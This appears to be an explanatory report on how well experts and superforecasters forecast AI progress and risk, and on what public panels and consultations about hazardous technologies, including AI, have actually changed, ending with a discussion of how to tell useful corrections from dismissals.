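| At least 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction because of AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 25% | 2–3% |

The specialists and superforecasters hardly persuaded each other. On extinction from AI, the specialists started at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists still put the risk about eight times as high. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed one of the organisers, who remembered a specialist basing a forecast on a philosopher's book. A superforecaster replied that the book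 was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two made no progress.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they wouldn't soon face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. Practical problems are another possible explanation. In comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained of slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, and one had often waited more than a week for a reply.

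But more time and better conversation may not have helped. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours working on the subject together. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They came to understand each other's arguments but still didn't agree. Karger reports that on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years the groups were surprisingly close, at 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was apparently about when AI would become dangerous.

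The specialists' higher risk estimates may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Specialists who dismissed the subject were unlikely to volunteer for months of unfamiliar work. But three superforecasters turned down the invitation because they thought the risks were too small to be interesting, so the superforecasters who took part may also have been unusually worried.

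The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the other two groups. When the organisers showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people chose the lowest number on the list, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". An official who relied on the survey could therefore get answers hundreds of thousands of times apart, depending on the question's wording. Specialists and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the wording, but they were not given the same test.

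### How the forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with them. Four questions concerned AI's results on standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI did better than either group had expected. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

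| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On average, specialists had thought these four results about two and a half times as likely as superforecasters had. This is evidence that specialists understood AI better, but it is weaker than four separate successes would be, because the same few improvements in language models led to all four results. Anyone who expected one would probably have expected the rest.

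Specialists may also expect more of their own technology. Specialists and superforecasters were both too optimistic about green energy, but the specialists were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Specialists also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by more than superforecasters did. A specialist's accurate forecasts about AI may therefore reflect enthusiasm for new technology in general rather than better judgment.

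Across all resolved questions, specialists in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two rules that require no expertise: assuming that nothing will change, and assuming that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen.

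Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend. This would make sense if many forecasters made the same mistakes.

Goldman hoped that novices could use track records to choose whom to trust, and the tournament is a rare chance to test this on the gravest risks. Using track records this way doesn't seem to work yet. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters didn't lean towards either side. Knowing who was right about the Olympiad gives an official almost no help in deciding whether to believe 3% or 0.38%.

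### Todd's scores for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts about AI progress show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that readers would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

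Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, thought models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

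Specialists were also badly wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

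Todd explains two of his own mistakes, and neither came from a lack of technical knowledge. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to its earlier trend. He also misread low scores. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had thought of it as similar to going from 10% to 12%. A non-specialist who is comfortable with logarithms could have avoided the second mistake.

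Besides having expertise, company leaders could see models that their companies hadn't released. Their forecasts about the pace of progress deserved more weight than a novice following Goldman's advice to look at interests would have given them. That novice would have discounted the forecasts heavily because the leaders make money when people believe in AI. Their assurances about safety may not deserve the same trust, because promises about capabilities are soon tested in public, while overconfidence about safeguards may go unnoticed for years.

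Todd also has a stake in this comparison, because he published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. His comparison is informal, and many of its questions concern tests on which AI happened to advance quickly. But the revenue figures and the tournament results support his conclusion, so specialists probably did forecast AI's pace better than superforecasters in this period.

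### The 2026 timelines

Superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular AI panel. One question defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Reports often quote only the dates, which makes the forecasts sound more confident than they are. The experts' forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, because they give an 80% chance that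 it happens and, if it does, an even chance that it happens by then.

The panel also predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Before the survey closed, a new model reached three hours, which was about what all three groups expected by the end of the year. In October, Todd thought AI was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. If that pace continues, AI will reach eight hours in 2027, and the public's median will have been about ten years too late. Asking more members of the public wouldn't have corrected this, because the typical answer was too late.

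Superforecasters expected slower progress than specialists in 2022, but now expect some milestones sooner. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had, while the public's estimate had barely changed. Technical knowledge helped specialists notice the change earlier, but good forecasters without it have largely caught up. The panel's "experts" include economists and policy researchers, so not all of them are specialists in the strict sense. If machine learning researchers forecast better than the economists, the combined median would not show it.

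### Social effects and acceptable risk

Nearly all the forecasts on which specialists did better were about test scores, revenue and similar measures of AI itself. There is much less evidence on who can predict AI's effects on society. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd reports that they were right. Since nearly everyone agreed, this result doesn't show whether specialists predict such effects better than other people do.

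They disagree sharply about what comes next, as the estimates of 25% and 2–3% for explosive economic growth show. AI specialists know more about what models will be able to do, but growth also depends on how quickly firms reorganise, what regulators allow and what people want to buy. Karger points out that economists still don't agree on how much the internet added to growth over the past 30 years, even though they have the data. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked 69 prominent economists what they expect of AI, along with 52 people who know AI from industry or policy work, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The survey closed in February 2026, so it will be some years before we know which group understood the economy best.

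Some answers in these surveys can never be scored for accuracy because they depend partly on values. In the 2026 panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The public may be underestimating AI again, but two people could also foresee the same future, with cheaper medicine and fewer close friendships, and disagree about whether it was better. About two-thirds of both the experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from how much they mind that effect.

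Whether the disagreement between forecasters matters also depends on how much risk officials will accept. Suppose three officials are deciding whether to let AI development continue, and the highest risk of extinction by 2100 they would accept is 0.1%, 1% and 5% respectively. The first will refuse and the third will agree whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the specialists' 3% is right. Only the second needs to know which group to believe, because the 1% limit falls between the two estimates.

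## What public panels and consultations have changed

The official with the 1% limit could ask the people who bear the risk whether 1% is right. Governments and companies have consulted the public about hazardous technologies many times since the 1970s, and the results range from a new law to a report that nobody acted on. In genetics, scientists wrote rules for certain experiments, and within two years the residents of one city wrote rules for the same experiments.

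### Asilomar and the Cambridge board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

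The following February, about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger and to postpone a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1, which was little more than good practice, to P4, for the most dangerous work.

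Asilomar is good evidence for leaving technical decisions to specialists. Biologists stopped their own experiments before anyone was harmed, which few industries have done. But the organisers kept biological weapons and genetically altering people off the agenda, and nobody at the meeting represented people who lived near the laboratories.

Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in an old building that had ants. Harvard biologists disagreed in public about whether the laboratory would be safe. In July 1976, after two heated hearings, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, which it later extended. It also asked for a board of residents to study whether the P3 experiments might harm public health in the city.

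The city manager appointed the board, and none of its members worked on recombinant DNA. The owner of a heating-oil business chaired it. Other members included a structural engineer, a doctor, a nurse who was also a nun, and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science. They met for about four months, visited laboratories and heard many hours of testimony from scientists on both sides. They held a mock trial in which the two sides questioned each other and the board acted as the jury.

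In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the P3 work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Laboratories would have to train their staff, use bacteria too weak to survive easily outside the lab, and try to check whether any of the organisms had survived in their workers. Each institution's safety committee would need a member from the community, and a new city committee would oversee them all. The board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge couldn't justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". In February the council wrote the NIH guidelines and the extra conditions into law, and banned P4 work in the city.

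So lay people can learn enough about a technical dispute to write workable rules for it, at least when they have four months and a narrow question. It's less clear that their rules made anyone safer. Researchers soon concluded that the dangers were much smaller than they had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. On the other hand, the process delayed Harvard by only about seven months. Some people credit the city's clear rules with attracting biotechnology companies such as Biogen in the 1980s, although the companies would probably have come anyway to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

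The eight panel members the city manager picked weren't a cross-section of Cambridge. Two of them, a doctor and an engineer, were closer to outside experts than to lay citizens. But unlike with most later exercises, it is easy to say who took part, what they were told, what they recommended and what decision changed.

### GM Nation? and who turns up

In June and July 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or fill in a form, and about 37,000 people sent in forms. The organisers supplied a booklet, a video and a CD-ROM that set out arguments for and against. The government had also commissioned a review of the science, but it came out after the debate closed.

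In just over half of the forms, respondents said that nobody should ever grow GM crops in Britain. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of the public soon after the debate and published the results in 2005. A little over a third opposed GM food, around one in seven supported it, and about four in ten neither supported nor opposed it. The questions weren't identical, but the large undecided group in the survey was almost absent from the open debate.

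Self-selection can produce a gap like this even when nobody manipulates the process. Suppose that 36% of a city's 100,000 adults oppose a technology, 14% support it and 50% have no strong view. If 5% of opponents, 2% of supporters and 0.5% of everyone else go to a meeting, the audience will be 1,800 opponents, 280 supporters and 250 people with no strong view. Opponents would make up 77% of the audience, compared with 36% of the city's adults.

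Selection by lot invites people at random, including those who may not care about the subject. This reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, because people can decline. For example, if 36% of a city's residents oppose a technology and opponents accept invitations twice as often as everyone else, they will make up about 53% of the volunteers. Organisers therefore usually draw the final panel from the volunteers so that it matches the population on age, sex, region and education. This doesn't correct for views about the technology unless the organisers ask about those too.

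The organisers of GM Nation? tried something similar on a small scale. They recruited 77 people who hadn't come forward by themselves and had them meet twice, with two weeks in between to read about the subject. As they learned more, these people became more doubtful about GM crops, though also more willing to see benefits for medicine and poorer countries. Their growing doubt is hard to reconcile with the deficit model, under which more information should have made them more supportive of GM crops.

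In March 2004 the government decided to judge GM crops case by case. It approved one type of maize, with conditions, and opposed the growing of GM beet and oilseed rape. This matched the results of large field trials, which had found that the way farmers managed GM beet and rape was worse for wildlife than conventional growing, while the way they managed GM maize was better. The maize's maker withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions. Opponents of GM crops got most of what they wanted, but the field trials explain the government's decision better than the 37,000 forms do. Public hostility may have mattered more to supermarkets and seed companies, which had to sell GM products.

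### Anthropic's public constitution

Twenty years later, in 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to write a list of principles for AI. The participants were chosen to reflect the population by age, sex, income and region. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a list of this kind, which it calls a constitution, and its own staff had compiled the existing one.

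Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They saw a brief introduction and some sample rules, but heard no expert evidence and couldn't talk face to face. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers kept the statements that had support across different groups of voters, removed duplicates and reworded what remained as principles.

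About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained a small model on each version and found that the two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias.

The experiment worked, but Anthropic didn't adopt the public constitution for its products. In March 2024 it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer document, written mainly by its staff with comments from outside experts. The thousand participants therefore contributed one principle, which is more than many consultations achieve, though the phrase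 "publicly written constitution" perhaps suggests a larger public role.

The method also favoured uncontroversial rules, because it kept only the statements that most groups liked. That is a sensible way to write a code of conduct, but it leaves out the questions on which people disagree. A company couldn't use it to find out, for example, how much risk of a cyberattack people would accept in return for a better model.

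### Three governments ask for comments

Governments more often publish a document and invite comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia:

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models whose weights anyone can download | A national plan for adopting AI | Safe and responsible AI |
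| Open for | Five weeks in 2024 | Just over a week in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| What people were told | Background notes and 9 questions with 52 sub-questions | A draft plan, which the call for comments didn't include | A discussion paper and further reading |
| What the government said it did with the comments | Said it had "listened to concerns" | Said they had improved the plan | Published a response, and linked some comments to actions |

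Few people answered all of the American questions. In Colombia, where more than half of the replies came from academics, one person complained of trouble finding the draft. The ministry published the final plan six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but didn't show which ones those were.

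Australia did more, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller meetings. Its response credited particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. A scandal may have helped turnout, as a royal commission reported during the consultation on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money back from people on welfare. Members of the public asked for specialist oversight in their comments, and the clearest result was a temporary expert group that worked until September 2024 to help design safeguards for AI.

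Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems a bit harsh on Australia, which did respond modestly by setting up a group that people had asked for. They also emphasize that far less than 1% of each population replied, but the number of people matters less than how they were chosen and what they were asked. A panel of 150 people drawn by lot from the European Union would give a much better idea of what the public thinks than the 326 American commenters did, even though it would be a smaller share of its population.

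The American case also shows how hard it is to tell whether public comments influenced a decision. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured openly available models, and the government's July 2024 report advised against restricting them for the time being. The report doesn't connect its conclusions to the comments, so readers can't tell whether officials were persuaded by the comments, already held that view, or listened to companies that said the same thing.

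### California, Brussels and the United Nations

In May 2026 California invited every resident to give their views on AI through an online programme called Engaged California. According to the California governor's office (2026), in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, the programme's October report found that participants most wanted AI companies held accountable for harm, protection from AI's demands on natural resources, and rules for where and how anyone may use AI. Individual suggestions included testing models for bias before release and making companies "open up their black box".

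The governor's office doesn't say how many people took part, and because anyone could join, these priorities may mainly be those of people who already cared about AI. It says the recommendations will "help guide policy decisions", and mentions them next to a list of the state's AI laws. One of those, a law on transparency for the most advanced models, had been in force for months when the programme opened statewide, so it can't have resulted from the programme. The state has had only two months to act on the AI report. A fairer test would be to list what it did with each of the 19 recommendations from the programme's earlier pilot, which followed the Los Angeles fires.

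A European panel instead chose its members at random. Around 150 people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months and agreed on 23 recommendations about democratic resilience, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. AI was one of many topics, along with social media, political transparency, inequality and preparing for crises, whereas the Cambridge board spent four months on one kind of laboratory. The European panel's breadth probably explains why its recommendations fall under headings as general as better media literacy and safer online spaces.

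The 150-member panel finished on 22 November 2026, so it has hardly had time to change anything. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports that the proposals will inform the Commission's work and build on an initiative it had announced a year earlier. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who received them, said they "reinforce our commitment" to strengthening trust and making online spaces safer. Her remark was polite, but it also suggests that the panel mostly asked for what the Commission already meant to do, which would make the panel's influence harder to see. According to the European Commission's *Citizens' Engagement Platform*, the Commission has run several earlier panels, including ones on the EU budget and on hatred in society, so researchers could check what became of those.

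Some campaigners want citizens to have a regular place in international talks. Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, proposes to put community assemblies and global deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". It launched a white paper in July 2026, sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance later that month, and spent September designing a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. It has organised supporters but has not yet changed a decision. Its supporters include the research institute that partly funded Aaronson and Moreno's comparison. The critics of official consultations and the promoters of assemblies therefore overlap, although this doesn't make the comparison wrong.

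### The legibility trap

The main criticism of all this is that institutions absorb participation without letting it change anything. An agency holds meetings, counts them, reports the count and does what it had planned. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why this keeps happening even where officials are sincere. They call their explanation the legibility trap, and it has three parts:

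- An agency can account only for the participation it has recorded.
- It decides what kinds of input to record before anyone speaks, for example in a contract or a reporting form.
- The objections that would limit the agency most, such as "don't use this system at all", don't fit those categories.

If they are right, a friendlier workshop won't help, because the workshop's required form has no space for the answer that matters.

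Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents from three American cases. One was a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to score families for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The county described community engagement as a priority and mentioned six meetings. The attendees were officials, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents shows the families scored by the tool taking part, or anyone considering the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children.

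Detroit police began using face recognition in 2017 under a contract that the city signed without public input. Residents opposed it at several hearings, but the council extended the contract in September 2020. The activist Tawana Petty had told the council that the technology was racially biased, and that mostly white cities were banning it while Detroit used it on Black residents. A councillor who voted for the extension cited what crime victims wanted. The following year the council passed a law requiring a hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, but the law exempts emergencies, which the police themselves define.

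Oakland, California, came closest to giving residents real power. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's advice and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a campaign group went to court because the police hadn't handed over documents the commission had asked for.

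The Allegheny case is convincing because the process left out the people it concerned, and the county's own description hides that gap by calling service providers the community. Detroit is harder to interpret. Petty spoke and the councillors heard her, but most of them disagreed. Having a say doesn't guarantee the result a speaker wants, and some residents did want the police to have the technology. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a claim about racial injustice as a mere preference about policing. They may well be right, but their evidence on the meeting comes from a local radio station's report, which is bound to leave out most of what councillors said.

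The theory might also be able to explain any result. When Oakland's commission gained legal power, the researchers concluded that the trap had moved from whether the city would acknowledge opposition to whether it would obey the law. They do say they would be wrong if a well-designed process had made a public AI system accountable to a community without any outside legal authority, but they found no such case.

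They also identify what Oakland had that the other places lacked. The law allowed a refusal before any particular proposal came up. The commission was independent of the police, who had to justify the technology and report on it every year. Cambridge had nearly the same conditions in 1976. Its moratorium was already in place when the board first met, the board didn't answer to Harvard, Harvard had to make its case, and a city committee kept watch afterwards. GM Nation? had none of these conditions. The AIDS activists who changed drug trials had no law behind them, but they could refuse because researchers needed patients to enrol. Four cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that participants have more influence when somebody has to wait for their answer.

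### Audrey Tang's defence of assemblies

Audrey Tang, Landemore's co-author and Taiwan's first digital minister, has defended assemblies for years and has also run them. In 2023 Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project introduced "alignment assemblies", online forums where ordinary people discuss how companies and governments should use and regulate AI, according to TIME's *Audrey Tang*. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Tang that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could settle questions of AI policy. Tang answered that assemblies of randomly selected people, online and in person, were one of three methods that had to work at the same time, and that a global deliberation would need several levels.

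An early exercise with OpenAI began with a survey of 1,000 Americans. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs before the final report was ready, Tang's impression was that the main lesson was that nobody wanted OpenAI "randomly adjusting a monoculture for everyone", and that people wanted the company to answer to its users. An opinion poll could have shown as much, but polls give only broad indications of how people would judge different proposals, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* when introducing an interview with Tang. Tang argues that strangers in a small group tend to move on from whether they want something to the conditions under which they would accept it, which lawmakers need to know.

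Tang's best evidence comes from Taiwan, where in early 2024 fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of famous people to advertise fake investments online. The digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who reflected the population. They talked online in groups of about ten. They wanted platforms to verify who was paying for each advertisement and to share liability for fraudulent ones they ran without checking. In July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that included both ideas. Tang says that fake advertisements of this kind then fell by more than 90%.

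This is the clearest case of a citizens' panel on AI that ended in a law. The conditions were also close to ideal, because the question was narrow, almost everyone dislikes fraud, and the ministry that convened the assembly wanted to act and could draft the rules. Tang ran that ministry, and there was no comparison country to show how much the advertisements would have declined anyway. The assembly may have contributed more political cover than new ideas, since platforms would have found it easier to fight a ministry than 450 ordinary people who had agreed with it.

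The global assembly on the pace of AI that Landemore proposes would have to settle a much more divisive question, and no single government could turn its answer into law.

### Making institutions answer

The simplest remedy is a duty to respond. Before a panel meets, the body that convenes it promises to answer every recommendation in writing by a fixed date, saying whether it will accept, change or reject it and why. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and its parliament has to give reasons when it doesn't follow a recommendation. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, compared their answers with its own rules, and published which changes it would adopt, postpone or decline.

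Officials with a duty to respond to comments can still reject them, but when they give reasons, other people can check those reasons. If Colombia's ministry had needed to answer each of the 73 comments individually, it probably couldn't have finished in six days.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a more ambitious record, the Participation Ledger, which would link each contribution to whatever it changed. Suppose a wheelchair user complains that a city's planning software keeps drawing street designs with steps and no ramps. The ledger would store the complaint, the change engineers made in response, and a test that compares the designs before and after. The city would repeat the test on every new version of the software, so that an update couldn't bring back the steps unnoticed. Community representatives could also get the right to pause a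 feature, and contributors could keep being paid while their tests remain useful.

Mushkani's proposed ledger draws on four city planning projects. Mushkani found that all four described participation mostly in narrative form and linked few contributions to specific changes. Nobody has yet shown that the ledger gives people more influence in practice. So far, Mushkani has checked only that the format works and planned how to evaluate it.

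Pandey and Saxena also distrust solutions like the ledger, because a more detailed record can still omit whatever the form has no box for. The ledger suits the complaint about ramps, which engineers can fix and test. It is much less suited to a demand to scrap the software, because there is no change to link the demand to unless the city agrees. Pandey and Saxena would require agencies to publish such demands along with other dissent, and to pay for independent reviewers. An agency that failed an annual review would lose the right to use the system. The two proposals could be combined by adding to the ledger a list of refused demands, with the reason for each refusal and the name of the official who gave it.

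A record should also include the disagreements among participants. In Mushkani's (2026) thesis, *The urban right to AI*, Montreal residents compared images from an ordinary image generator with images from a version that researchers had adjusted to local preferences. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. An official told only that people with a preference chose the adjusted version by more than two to one would think the public had made up its mind, even though only a third of all the judgements favoured that version.

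## How to tell a useful correction from a dismissal

An agency required to answer every recommendation in writing can still answer badly. If officials reject a proposal because residents "misunderstood the technology", they may have found a real mistake or may just not want to discuss the proposal. The same is true when specialists reply to an economist or a teacher.

A useful correction is a remark that changes or sharpens a specific claim and says what follows for the conclusion. A dismissal is a remark that rejects a contribution because of who made it, without answering what the person said. Four questions help to tell them apart:

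- Does the critic name a specific claim?
- Does the critic give a reason that somebody else can check?
- Does the critic say whether the conclusion still stands?
- Would the critic say the same thing to an ally who made the same claim?

### Three replies to a teacher

Suppose a school district plans to make every pupil do maths homework with an AI tutor, and a teacher writes to the school board to object. After two wrong answers, she says, the tutor looks up the right one and shows it, so pupils type nonsense twice and copy the result. She expects weaker pupils to learn less. Three people who support the rule reply:

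- An engineer who worked on the tutor writes that the teacher is describing last spring's version. The current one gives only hints, as she can see by trying it, so pupils can no longer copy the answer. The engineer adds that weaker pupils might still learn less, because nobody has compared their test results.
- A machine learning researcher writes that people who have never trained a model shouldn't tell schools how to use one.
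- A software consultant writes that the tutor doesn't "look up" answers, because a language model generates them, and that anyone who doesn't know this has no business commenting on the rule.

| | Engineer | Researcher | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific claim? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives a reason others can check? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says whether the conclusion still stands? | Yes, part of it | No | No |
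| Would say it to an ally? | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |

The consultant is right that the model generates its answers. But pupils can copy a generated answer as easily as one from a list, so the teacher's objection is as strong as before. If the consultant had added that the detail made no difference to the teacher's argument, the correction would have been small and harmless. Without that, it only shows what everyone already knew, that the teacher isn't a specialist.

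Asking whether a critic would have corrected an ally for the same mistake is mostly useful to the critic, since nobody else can be sure of the answer. If a teacher who liked the rule had written that the tutor "looks up" answers, the consultant would probably have let it pass. A correction can still be right when the critic fails this test. Even if the engineer corrected only opponents of the rule, the tutor would still have changed since spring. But a board that hears only from such critics will learn about mistakes on only one side.

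These questions apply to factual claims. If the teacher had written that she would rather children learned maths from a person, there would have been no mistake to correct. Specialists could disagree with her, but with no more authority than other citizens.

A good correction can fail to persuade anyone. Cumbrian farmers warned that fencing in the sheep would spoil the bentonite trial. They named a specific problem and gave a reason, but by Wynne's account the scientists ignored them.

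### Disbelief and prejudice

*Testimonial Injustice*, by the philosopher Fricker (2007), begins with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge suspects, correctly, that Ripley has murdered her fiancé. Her fiancé's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He may mean it kindly, but he misses the truth and treats her as someone who can't know things.

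Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice makes a listener give a speaker too little credibility. In the central case, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity, such as race or gender. Fricker thinks listeners have a duty to believe people as far as the evidence suggests that they are telling the truth.

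Fricker explains why a dismissal can wrong someone as well as waste information, but she doesn't consider every dismissal an injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she is talking to and finds him listed under medical sciences. When he criticises a theory in her specialism, she gives his opinion less weight than she would give a fellow ethicist's. He is in fact an ethicist employed by a medical department. Fricker calls this an innocent error, and thinks it wouldn't have been a testimonial injustice even if the web search had been careless.

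The researcher who told the teacher to keep quiet falls somewhere in between. Having trained a model is evidence of expertise on some questions, so asking whether the teacher has done so isn't prejudice in itself. It would look more like prejudice if the researcher listened to a male engineer who had also never trained a model. The school board loses the same information whether or not the researcher is prejudiced, so it has a reason to consider what the teacher said before anyone works out the researcher's motives.

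People can also get too much credibility. Fricker describes a professor who asks a junior colleague to criticise a paper before a conference. The colleague admires the professor, gives the paper too much benefit of the doubt and leaves its faults for the conference audience to find. Specialists who correct only their opponents let their allies down in a similar way.

### Requirements that change with the opponent

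The physicist John Tyndall lectured to the public in Victorian Britain and wanted more money and university posts for scientists. He described science differently when comparing it with each of its two rivals for public respect. Compared with religion, he said, science was practical and relied on observable facts. Compared with the work of engineers and craftsmen, who had built steam engines without much help from scientists, it was theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake, like reading Homer. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) uses the term "boundary-work" for choosing which features of science to emphasise to separate it from something else. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of lying, because science really is both practical and theoretical.

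Readers can apply Gieryn's idea by comparing several of a specialist's replies. Suppose a specialist tells a worried economist that only people who build models understand AI, and then tells a worried model-builder that engineers never see the wider picture. Each requirement might be reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the specialist is choosing requirements to exclude people who worry.

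People who keep outsiders out of a field may still be right about the ideas they exclude. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists and their supporters excluded phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged the leading phrenologist, George Combe, to produce one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on the theory. That challenge would have worked just as well against a true theory that anatomists disliked.

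But Hamilton also tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. His measurements suggested the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, which made it very hard for any measurement to count against him. Although Hamilton wasn't an anatomist himself, his measurements were therefore a much better reason to reject phrenology than the absence of an anatomist.

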